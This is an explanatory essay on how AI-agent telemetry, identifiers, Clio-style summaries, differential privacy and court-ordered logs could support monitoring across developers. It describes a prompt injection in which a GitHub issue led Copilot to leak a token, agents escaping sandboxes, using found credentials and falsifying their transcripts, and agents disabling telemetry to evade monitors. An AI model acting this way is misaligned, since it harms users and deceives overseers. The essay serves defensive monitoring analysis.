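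*OpenAI's Telemetry*, an opinion post from Asimov's Addendum, argues that such a standard would let auditors compare AI systems across companies. That seems right in principle, but for now an auditor who received files from all five agents would still have to translate several of them into a common format.

### What the format leaves out

With the default settings, a trace from the bank would show that its agent opened a website and searched a database, but not what the bank had asked for or what the page contained. An investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had followed the bank's instructions or the fraudster's. Wang adds that the conventions don't expose a model's private reasoning, although some agents write reasoning text that an operator could choose to save.

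The spans also record only what an agent attempted, not what happened as a result. Kovrr gives the example of RoguePilot, an attack that the security company Orca disclosed in February 2026. A hidden instruction in a GitHub issue led Copilot to open a crafted set of code changes and leak an access token for the repository. Copilot's span would show a completed tool call, just as it would for harmless code. To find the theft, someone would have to compare the span with records from the system that Copilot acted on.

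Kovrr checked all 63 of OpenTelemetry's generative-AI fields and four MCP fields, and found none for approval, consent or permission. Four of the five agents record something similar under their own field names, and Gemini CLI distinguishes a person's approval from an automatic one. The fifth, Copilot CLI, follows the standard most closely and records nothing about approval. A company that kept only the standard fields would lose the record of who approved an action.

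Sampling loses whole events. OpenTelemetry descends from Dapper, a Google system from 2010 that kept one trace in 1,024. If three developers each sample at random at about that rate, the chance that all three keep the fraudster's session is roughly one in a billion. They could instead select spans by their recorded fields, but the fields that should be available under OpenTelemetry when a program decides whether to keep a span are the operation type, provider, model, and server address and port. None of these shows whether a request is dangerous. Waiting until each trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it would work better but cost more.

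An agent with its telemetry switched off also looks the same as an idle one. All five agents take their settings from a file or variable that the user can change, although administrators can now impose settings on Claude Code and Copilot. Kovrr recommends an alert for when the records stop arriving. It did not test any agent that was trying to hide, so its results don't show how reliable these records would be for agents like those in July.

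### Agent identifiers

OpenTelemetry has a field for an agent's ID but no rule about who issues the ID or how an outsider could check it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for this that gives each instance of a system its own identifier. An instance is roughly one session, with one user and one history of interaction. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 but also leads to information about the whole model.

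The identifier would have one part for the system and another for the session. It would link to a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that this one had created or that had created it. The company that runs the system for its users, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, would issue the identifier, since it can usually see a new session begin. The agent would present its identifier to each service it used. *Visibility into AI Agents*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, compares this to the header that a browser sends with a web request.

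Chan and colleagues imagine a user who has an agent make scam phone calls. The agent creates several other agents, some with different companies' models, and each presents an identifier that links back to the first agent. The telephone company stores the identifiers with its call records, and the police follow the links to the user. The paper concedes that police could probably trace the user through network addresses, and that the identifiers might only save time.

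Agent identifiers might save more time in a case like the one in July, when Hugging Face needed to know whom to call. But the agents in that case worked partly from another company's machines, using credentials they had found, and their requests from there would probably not have carried an identifier added by OpenAI's harness. Identifiers are useful for dealing with a malfunctioning agent that still runs where its operator put it.

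An identifier can be missing for more ordinary reasons. A person who downloads a model and runs it privately has no company to issue one. A user can copy an old session's contents into a new one and break the link between them, or build an agent from two companies' models so that neither company sees the whole agent. Banks and telephone companies could require identifiers or slow down agents that have none. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly for agents that move money or contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services.

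An identifier can also be false. Someone might alter it on its way to a service, invent one and attribute it to a real company, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption protects against alteration, and digital signatures protect against invented identifiers. Reuse of a genuine identifier is harder to prevent, because the issuer has to bind the identifier to a particular output. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could also steal identifiers. If investigators trusted identifiers too much, they could accuse an innocent user who had no way to show that the system was wrong. Chan and colleagues say that an identifier should not be the only evidence.

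A reliable identifier also creates a privacy risk, because companies could use it to track the agent's user. Chan and colleagues compare it to the cookies that track people between websites. If the same agent books a clinic, pays a lawyer and searches for a flight, the three companies involved can compare identifiers and learn a lot about the user without knowing their name. The issuer may also keep a list that connects identifiers to accounts, which thieves could steal and governments could demand. Showing different details to different parties would reduce the risk, as would using a new identifier for each session.

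But new identifiers for each session would make the fraudster harder to find. The three developers he uses would issue three unrelated identifiers, and nothing would link them because he started each session himself, rather than through a parent agent. The developers would have to compare something about him, such as his payment card, to see that he was one person. Stein and colleagues have a more modest aim. They want governments to support identifiers that show which developer is accountable for an agent, and this wouldn't require anyone to track users.

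### Adding up weak signals

Matching and duplicates matter so much because of how evidence combines. Suppose the odds that a group of accounts belongs to a coordinated campaign start at 1 to 100,000. Each developer has a weak signal that is 50 times as likely to appear if there is a campaign as if there isn't, so each signal multiplies the odds by 50. (All the numbers are invented.)

With one signal, the odds are 50 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.05%, so a developer that investigated every such case would be right about once in 2,000. With three independent signals, the odds are 50 × 50 × 50 to 100,000, or 1.25 to 1, a probability of about 56%.

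| Evidence | Correct odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 50 to 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Two independent signals | 2,500 to 100,000 | 2.4% |
| Three independent signals | 125,000 to 100,000 | 56% |
| Three copies of one signal | 50 to 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Three signals, one of them from a stranger's account | 2,500 to 100,000 | 2.4% |

The best argument for pooling records is that three developers who each have too little evidence to justify a phone call may together have a case. The evidence would still be weak, since 44 in 100 such cases would be innocent, so it would justify further investigation but not closing anyone's account.

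Copies of one signal can look like independent signals. Suppose the first developer warns the other two about the fraudster's network address. They add it to their watch lists, flag accounts that use it and report those flags back. The pool now has flags from three companies, but they all rest on one observation, so the probability should still be 0.05%. Comparing trace IDs wouldn't reveal the problem, because each flag is a separate entry in a separate system. Each shared signal would need a note of where it came from. Conversely, if the fraudster sends the same prompt to three developers, a program that deletes identical entries will reduce three real events to one.

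Signals can also partly overlap, for instance because the developers trained their filters on similar data. If the second and third signals each multiply the odds by five instead of 50, the answer is about 1.2%. The answer depends heavily on the multiplier, which nobody is likely to know very well.

A wrong match can implicate an innocent person and leave the fraudster's real account undetected. Suppose the third account belongs to a journalist researching import fraud, who shares a network address with the fraudster because they use the same VPN service. Her flag is not evidence about him, so the correct figure is 2.4%, but the system still reports 56% and treats her as part of the campaign. His real third account has not been found. If the analyst misses all the matches, the pool contains three unconnected cases at 0.05% each, and the companies have shared their customers' data without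 any benefit.

### Uber's records of its own agents

Matching is much easier inside one company, which knows who uses each laptop. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to monitor AI agents on its staff's computers. The system had run for more than ten months, reaching over 7,200 machines and processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. It covers corporate MacBooks, so these figures do not describe all of Uber's use of AI.

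A small program on each laptop reads the history files of three coding tools, Cursor, Cline and Claude Code, once an hour. It reconstructs each session, including the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls and their results, and adds a list of installed software. Cursor and Cline can run models from several developers, so Uber probably already has a small collection of records covering competing developers' models, without asking any of those developers.

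The designers also considered a gateway, a server that all traffic to models and tools passes through, but rejected it as the main source because it would miss much of the context. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway, agrees that gateways can't record planning or tool use that happens locally. Reading the tools' own files is vulnerable to tampering, because the files are on the same machine as the agent. An agent able to edit them would have up to an hour to do so before the next collection.

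One model runs a light check on every session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones by looking up the tool's source code, known attacks and company policy. Li and colleagues tested this system on 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. It caught 28 of the 42 with no false alarms, while the best of three rival systems caught 17 with 34 false alarms. Li's system caught only one in five cases of permission abuse. Without the light check, it caught about 80% of the attacks but raised two false alarms and cost 29% more to run. Uber's team designed both the system and the test, but has published them for others to try.

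In live use, however, 34% of the alerts that went to human reviewers were real problems, 17% were real but harmless (mostly Uber's own security staff testing its defences) and 49% were false, often because an agent had been working on a large, complicated codebase. Nobody knows how many attacks the system missed, because finding out would require checking the sessions it did not flag.

The most common real problem was employees and their tools sending passwords and keys outside the company, rather than agents being hijacked. ADR found hundreds of these exposures, often after the secret had already left. Uber then added a simple text filter that checks prompts before they go to Cursor or Claude Code, which was more useful for this problem than a record of what had gone wrong. The filter flagged 212 different credentials, and 206 of those flags were correct.

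Uber keeps the records for 13 months, long enough to investigate an attack that took months to surface. Only security staff may read them. Automatic scans remove secrets where they can, and the company's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before launch. These details come from Uber's own account. Even with these safeguards, the store holds more than a year of what employees typed. The long retention is also less useful when Uber needs to compare its records with another company's. If AWS had kept prompts for 30 days, for example, Uber could only compare sessions from the last 30 days.

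### Are deployers the place to start?

A company's own records are probably enough to investigate attacks on its agents. The company can collect nearly the whole trace, can usually tell which employee was using the agent, and can compare Claude's records with another model's without a competitor's permission. It can also check the agent's record of what it did against cloud, identity and device records, as Kovrr recommends, to see whether the action changed anything and whether the user had the right to do it. Matching these records takes some preparation because agents label their users differently. If several agents share one login, the company may only be able to narrow the user down to several suspects.

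However, few companies have engineers like Uber's, and even a good internal system covers only one company. Banks would still have to exchange threat indicators to warn each other about the importer's page. That would be a sensible next step and much easier than creating a common store of records.

Other deployers can do little about the fraudster, because he deploys his own agents and won't install Uber's software. Only the companies that serve him the models have records of what he asked, so they would have to compare those records. But they have promised to protect customer data, including the card number or address that would identify him as the same person across their records. Whether they can learn anything from each other's records without sharing such data depends on techniques for computing statistics over text without anyone reading it.

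## Counting without reading: Clio and statistics shared across companies

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a technique in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). AI models read a large sample of conversations with Claude, sort them into groups and write a short description of each group. Analysts see the descriptions and group sizes, but not the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

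Suppose the fraudster asks Claude for a fake company history. His request would go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What is left of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user writes to Claude | "Write a ten-year history of Marlow & Finch, furniture importers in Hull, to show our bank" |
| Extraction | A small model answers a set question, such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences without names or places | The user asked for a history of a furniture importer to show a bank |
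| Grouping | Another model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, and an algorithm groups answers with similar numbers | One of 300 requests for company histories |
| Minimum size | Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations | The group is large enough to stay |
| Description | A larger model reads 50 answers from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and two sentences | "Write histories for small companies" |
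| Privacy check | A model scores the description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes groups that reveal private information | The description passes |

By the end, there is no mention of the company, the town or the bank, which protects the fraudster's privacy as well as everyone else's. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad category and move to narrower ones. Web and mobile app development was the largest category in a sample of one million conversations, at just over 10%. Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret because knowing it could help an attacker estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

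### How accurate and how private

To test Clio's sorting, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about subjects such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. They think this is partly because some topics overlapped and partly because Claude is evasive about such subjects, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the test conversations.

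The lower figure is more relevant to safety monitoring. Both may be too high, since Claude wrote the conversations that it then sorted. But staff also checked summaries of 200 real conversations, half of which safety filters had flagged, and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in summaries of long conversations that covered several topics, where the summary left some topics out.

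To test privacy, the team had a model check material from 5,000 conversations for private information, defined as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. The model found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, in about 1.5% after extraction, and in none of the final descriptions. The model had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples, so the result is good evidence that leaks are rare in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

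### Finding coordinated abuse

Clio has helped Anthropic catch abuse that would be invisible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke the rules, but they came from a network of automated accounts. In another case, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. A third set of accounts was reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed all of these accounts. Because Clio groups requests by meaning, it could detect several of these operations that a simple search for matching text would have missed.

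However, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check for this work, and it can link the results to individual accounts. When a group looks suspicious, a few authorised staff read the conversations. These cases are therefore good evidence of what a company can do with its own records, but not of what several companies could find by exchanging descriptions that had been through every privacy step.

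Clio can also reveal mistakes in other safety tools. Anthropic compared its safety filters with a model's rating of how worrying each conversation was. The filters had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text. Developers could easily share such findings without sharing customer data, and the findings might well apply to a rival's filters.

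Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is no use for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns across many conversations. The fraudster's request is a milder example of this problem, since it ended up among 300 requests for company histories, and nearly all the others were probably innocent.

### Outside researchers and a disputed privacy audit

In 2025 Anthropic used Clio to study which economic tasks people do with Claude, in a sample of more than four million conversations. It has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and begun to let outsiders use it. Anthropic reports that teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. The Stanford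 team found that in over half of conversations people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo.

The researchers couldn't read the conversations to check whether Claude had sorted them sensibly. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with Claude's users. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading categories. The studies also left out business customers and anyone using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, so they would not have covered the bank's agent.

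Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. They consider one who plants conversations in the sample so that the published descriptions reveal what another user said. To test this, they built a local copy of Clio and hid invented medical conversations among real ones from WildChat. With Claude models and 1,000 real chats, an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could name the illness in 39% of cases, while guessing from the same facts succeeded in 22%. With 100,000 chats and an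 attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack revealed the illness in only 2% of cases, but the attacker could tell when it had worked, and the answer was then always right.

Anthropic accepts that such an attack is possible but considers it far too difficult to be worthwhile. An outsider would not know a study's questions or dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected at random from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers running a study, or people they know, could have that information. More people would know the plans for a study across several developers, but its larger sample would make the attack harder. The risk to any one user seems small on the present evidence, but "privacy-preserving" is too strong a description for a system that can fail in this way.

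### What would make the figures comparable

OpenAI has its own study of how people use ChatGPT, by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), which Rao and colleagues cite as an example of research on user data. Comparing such studies would be useful, for instance to see whether one company's users ask for help with fraud more often than another's. But each company produces its figures for its own purposes, so they can't be compared this way until the companies agree on several things.

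Companies sharing statistics would need to use the same categories. Clio creates its groups from the data, and Anthropic warns that two runs on the same conversations will produce different groups. It advises researchers who want to know how common something is to use fixed categories instead. The companies would also need to word the question the same way and allow the answer "nothing". If Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where it did nothing wrong. Even with identical questions, Claude and ChatGPT might sort the same conversation differently. The companies could measure this by having both models sort the same few thousand public conversations.

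Minimum group sizes have to match too, though even matching minimums can leave conversations uncounted. Suppose three developers each have 40 conversations about deceiving a bank's checks, and each publishes only groups of 50 or more. None of them publishes this group, so the public record omits all 120 conversations.

Shared statistics also depend on what each company counts. Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations in two ways, one of which made long conversations more likely to be selected. With that method, agents that work for hours would make up more of the sample than if every conversation had an equal chance. Definitions of a user also vary. Microsoft counts someone as an active user of its Copilot assistant after one deliberate action in 28 days, but as a habitual user only after activity in nine of the past twelve weeks, as Young explains in *Adoption Telemetry* (2026). A company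 that divided its incidents by its active users would look safer than one that divided them by its habitual users.

Differences between developers' users are harder to deal with. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two public collections of chats, coding was common in both, as it was among Claude's users. But one collection was full of requests to write prompts for an image generator, and the other had a large group of requests for sexual, hateful and abusive content, apparently from people testing what the models would do. If two developers reported different rates of abusive requests, the cause might be their customers rather than their models. Breaking the figures down by country and type of customer would help, but the smaller groups would be easier to identify. Clio, as Tamkin and colleagues describe it, does not support analysis by location.

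Developers also worry about helping competitors, but this obstacle, at least, has a mathematical solution.

### Adding up secret counts

Secure aggregation lets several companies calculate a total without revealing what each contributed. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have agreed on what counts as an attempt to deceive a bank's checks. Last month A found 4 attempts, B found 7 and C found 2. Each pair of developers agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. A and B choose 5, A and C choose 9, and B and C choose 3.

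| Developer | True count | Mask | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 18 |
| B | 7 | −5 + 3 = −2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | −9 − 3 = −12 | −10 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The holder receives 18, 5 and −10 and adds them up. The masks cancel out, leaving the total, 13. The holder can't work out A's count from the 18 because it doesn't know A's mask. A real system would choose masks from an enormous range, since small ones like these give some idea of the count.

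This would also solve the problem of the three groups of 40, because the companies could apply the minimum of 50 to the combined total of 120. Medical researchers use a related method, the federated query, in which each hospital or insurer runs the same query on its own data and returns only the result.

The total still reveals something about the individual counts. A knows that it contributed 4, so it learns that B and C had 9 between them. If there were only two developers, each would learn the other's exact count. With three, A and B could work out C's count by sharing their own with each other. A missing number would also make the total wrong. If C's never arrived, the holder would add 18 and 5 and get 23, when the true total for A and B is 11, so the system needs a way to remove the masks C shared with the others.

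For monitoring, the bigger weakness is that simple addition can't detect duplicates. If the fraudster used all three models, he accounts for three of the 13 attempts, but the total doesn't show that the same person made all three.

### Why noise suits trends and hides single events

Even a total can expose someone. Suppose it is 13 on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, after one customer has deleted her account. Anyone who knows that nothing else changed can infer that a developer had flagged her. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published figure. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition:

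Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are two sets of records that differ by one record, M is the procedure that produces the published figure, and E is any set of possible results. The formula means that adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε (epsilon) times as likely, plus a small allowance, δ, which is zero for a simple count. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

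If each person adds at most one to the count, noise of scale 1/ε is enough to protect them. The noise is a random whole number, positive or negative, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × size). At ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8, so the total of 13 might come out as 11 or 16. Including any one person can make a given result at most 1.65 times as likely.

Noise of this size hardly matters when measuring a trend. If the three developers had found 13,000 attempts, an error of 2.8 would be about 0.02%. Even a campaign of 40 accounts would stand out against a normal month of two or three.

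A single event, by contrast, is hard to detect through this noise. Suppose the holder wants to know whether a customer's agent broke out of its sandbox this week, and the true count is either zero or one. The published figure would be one or more in 62% of weeks with an escape and in 38% of weeks without one. If escapes happen in one week in 100, a published figure of one or more raises the probability of an escape that week from 1% to only about 1.6%.

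Waiting for a higher figure before raising the alarm wouldn't help. An alarm at five or more would go off less often, but it would still be only 1.65 times as likely in a week with an escape as in a week without one. No analysis of the published figure can remove this limit, because it comes from the privacy guarantee itself. A figure that reliably revealed one escape would also reveal one customer's record. At ε = 5 the holder would see the exact count about 99% of the time, but one record could make a result 148 times as likely, so the privacy protection would be weak.

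Developers can still share some rare events. When an agent escapes during a developer's own test, as in July, there may be no customer to protect, and the developer can tell other developers. If the agent belongs to a customer, a person could review the case and decide what to disclose. It would make sense to publish noisy totals for trends and report serious individual events through a separate channel.

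The protection is also weaker for people who contribute more than one record. Liu and colleagues protect individual conversations and list protecting whole users as an open problem. With ε = 0.5 for each conversation, someone with 20 conversations is protected only at ε = 10, where their presence could make a result about 22,000 times as likely. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, because each answer reveals a little more and an analyst can average out the noise.

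URANIA, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, applies differential privacy to descriptions of conversations as well as to counts. It adds noise when it groups conversations and again when it measures the size of each group. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. URANIA adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the description from the most common keywords without access to any conversation. Unlike Clio's protection, the guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model leaving out names.

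This privacy protection reduces detail. Liu and colleagues ran URANIA on a public collection of chats and compared it with a simplified copy of Clio. At the loosest privacy setting, URANIA covered 72% of the topics the copy had found. At the strictest, it covered only 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The values of ε for the main steps add up to 16 at the loosest setting and 4 at the strictest, both much looser than the 0.5 in the example. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, but small and unusual ones seem the most likely, and a safety team would often want to see those.

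Kairouz, one of the three people who attacked the copy of Clio, also worked on URANIA. Their criticism of Clio therefore comes partly from someone with an alternative to offer, though it may still be right.

### Sealed computers and false reports

Confidential computing would allow a more detailed comparison. The developers would send encrypted records to a computer whose processor isolates the data while an agreed program works on it, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The processor can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it is running. The developers can check this before they send anything.

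The program could compare payment cards across the three companies, link the fraudster's accounts to one person and count him once. It might then report to each developer only that its account has a match elsewhere. Secure aggregation can't make this comparison. But the developers would have to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever wrote the program, and researchers have found ways to extract data from such processors. The developers might also need their customers' permission to send the records, and a carelessly written program could still reveal too much in its results.

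All these methods protect the data, but they don't show that it is true. If B reports zero attempts instead of seven, it sends −2, and the holder calculates a total of 6. The total doesn't look wrong, because the mask hides false and honest counts equally well. Attestation can show that the agreed program ran, but not that B gave it all the records.

B might also report wrong figures in good faith. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts in July, and a count based on those transcripts would have included the false entries. Outsiders can also distort the figures by planting conversations to make a topic look more common than it is, although Anthropic thinks this would be very difficult in its own studies.

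The best remedy is probably a random check like the one METR made on OpenAI's transcripts. An auditor could visit each developer, choose records at random and check whether the developer had counted them correctly. Records from a bank or a tool provider would help show whether any of the developer's records were missing. But the auditor would have to read some customers' conversations, which these techniques are meant to avoid. Developers may not agree to that, and OpenAI fought in court against handing over 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

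## The court order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. Other publishers brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan handles them together. The publishers also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, so they wanted records of its output. The court had to decide who could keep, delete and read users' conversations with ChatGPT.

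### The order to stop deleting

In a US lawsuit, each side must preserve relevant evidence and hand it over on request, a process called discovery. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises discovery in this case, and District Judge Sidney Stein hears objections to her rulings. In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was still deleting chats. Wang refused to make OpenAI keep every chat, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the ones that users wanted deleted.

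OpenAI didn't say whether it would. Magistrate Judge Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore required it to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order made it disregard its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, and to businesses and governments. It also argued that the deleted conversations would add nothing to the tens of billions it was already keeping.

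Wang answered the second point in another *Order* (2025), on 16 May. She imagined a user who had used ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, then heard about the lawsuit and deleted the chats. If many users did this, the deleted chats would differ from the rest, and a sample of the rest would be misleading. Stein agreed in June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). A few users tried to join the case to defend their privacy, but the court refused because they weren't parties to it.

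OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). Most people could then delete their chats again. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, including chats people had tried to delete that summer, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to almost 90 web domains, mostly small news sites, wherever the users were.

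### The order to hand over the sample

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant results. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, saying it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

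The publishers needed the conversations that didn't mention them to measure how often ChatGPT copied an article and to check whether OpenAI's search had missed some cases. Mondaq's *OpenAI loses privacy gambit* adds that ordinary chats could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers.

Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Mondaq, he accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought three safeguards protected those interests well enough. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the lawyers could do with the evidence. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein replied that ChatGPT users, unlike people whose phones are tapped, had sent their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

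That distinction better explains why OpenAI may read the chats than why a newspaper's lawyers may. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that nobody asked or notified the users. Stein's ruling is also narrow. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he found Wang's decisions "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That test is lenient, and another judge might weigh privacy differently.

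Removing the identifying details led to another dispute. The version OpenAI produced in December had more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. The conversations predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

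### What the sample can prove

OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. At the same rate, 20 billion conversations would contain 24,000 cases, so the publishers could also cite the figure.

The publishers want the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the order and had to replace over a million of the conversations chosen for the sample. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers say the resulting sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT looked up news online. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that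 OpenAI denies violating the order.

Together, these replacements make up nearly a tenth of the sample. If the lost conversations were typical, they would have added only two or three cases to the 24. If they were mostly chats about the news, the true number could be far higher. As with the agents' transcripts in July, the reason the records are missing matters more than how many are missing.

In the motion, the publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. In May 2025 one of its engineers declared that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for particular content. The publishers say his later testimony contradicts this, but most of that testimony is redacted in the public copy of the motion. OpenAI denies this accusation too. Whoever is right, the judge spent months planning a sample while relying on OpenAI's description of its own systems.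 An outside monitor would often have to rely on a developer's description in the same way.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions. On 2 November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the copyright claims, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Four things people call ownership

OpenAI's terms say that, between the user and the company, the user keeps the rights to what they type and owns what ChatGPT writes back. Users can therefore publish their chats or reuse the text, but these rights didn't let them stop OpenAI from handing over copies under the court order, or even get a hearing.

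OpenAI stores the records, chooses their format and normally decides how long to keep them. According to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, Stein noted that nobody contested OpenAI's legal ownership of the logs, though he didn't have to settle that question. Possession also exposed OpenAI to the publishers' demand, because they could demand the logs only from a company that had them.

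Contracts give business customers control over their data. A contract limits what the developer can do with the data and may let the customer set the retention period. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told the court that it did not have "possession, custody, or control" of the logs of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. That position suited OpenAI in this lawsuit, but if it is right, anyone who wants those logs has to ask each customer. The bank in the earlier example, rather than the developer, would decide whether its agent's prompts went into a pooled store.

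A court can compel access to records it doesn't own. Its order in this case overrode users' deletions, OpenAI's policies and some of the company's contracts. Governments can also compel access, for example with a search warrant. But the records have to be relevant and within the court's reach, and a court can't recover conversations that nobody kept.

### How long companies keep conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic had fairly similar terms in 2025:

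| Service | Usual retention | What an investigator could still find |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats for 30 days | Years of history, except from people who deleted it |
| Claude, personal account | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Much the same, with more from users who allow training |
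| Either company's programming interface, standard terms | Up to 30 days | The last few weeks; Anthropic could keep flagged exchanges for two years |
| Either company's programming interface, zero retention | Nothing once the model has answered, with exceptions for legal duties and misuse | The customer's own logs and, at Anthropic, the safety filters' results |

The rules have since become stricter for some of the most capable models, such as Fable 5 on AWS.

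Under zero retention, a filter can still check each request as it passes, but nobody can search past requests. If a bank discovers the importer's hidden instruction in September, the developer can add it to the filter but can't search August's traffic for other victims. Keeping only flagged exchanges has a similar weakness, because the developer discards new attacks that the filter can't yet detect.

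Personal accounts, by contrast, often hold more than an investigator needs, but a user who wants to hide something can delete it.

### What European law would require

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot about an illness, and the chatbot's developer wants to send the conversation to a shared monitoring body in the United States. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies because the conversation could identify her.

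The developer would first need a legal basis. Consent is awkward because it has to be specific and the user could withdraw it at any time. A more likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires that the developer or the monitoring body have a real purpose, that the data be necessary for it, and that the user's interests not outweigh it. The GDPR helps here by mentioning fraud prevention and network protection as legitimate interests. But health information needs a further justification, such as explicit consent, and a monitoring body that took in whole chats could hardly avoid receiving some, because people mention their health in all sorts of conversations.

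The new purpose must also be compatible with the one for which the developer collected the data, unless the user consents or a law provides for the new use. Looking for attackers might well be compatible, while studying which products people prefer probably would not be. The developer would have to tell the user who receives her data, at least in its privacy notice.

The principle of data minimisation would allow the developer to send only what the purpose requires. A scrambled version of the fraudster's card number and the dates he was flagged might be enough to link his three accounts. Sending everything he wrote would be hard to justify.

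Sending data outside the European Economic Area requires another safeguard. The European Commission may have approved the destination's level of protection, or the two sides can sign standard contract clauses. American companies can also qualify by joining the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

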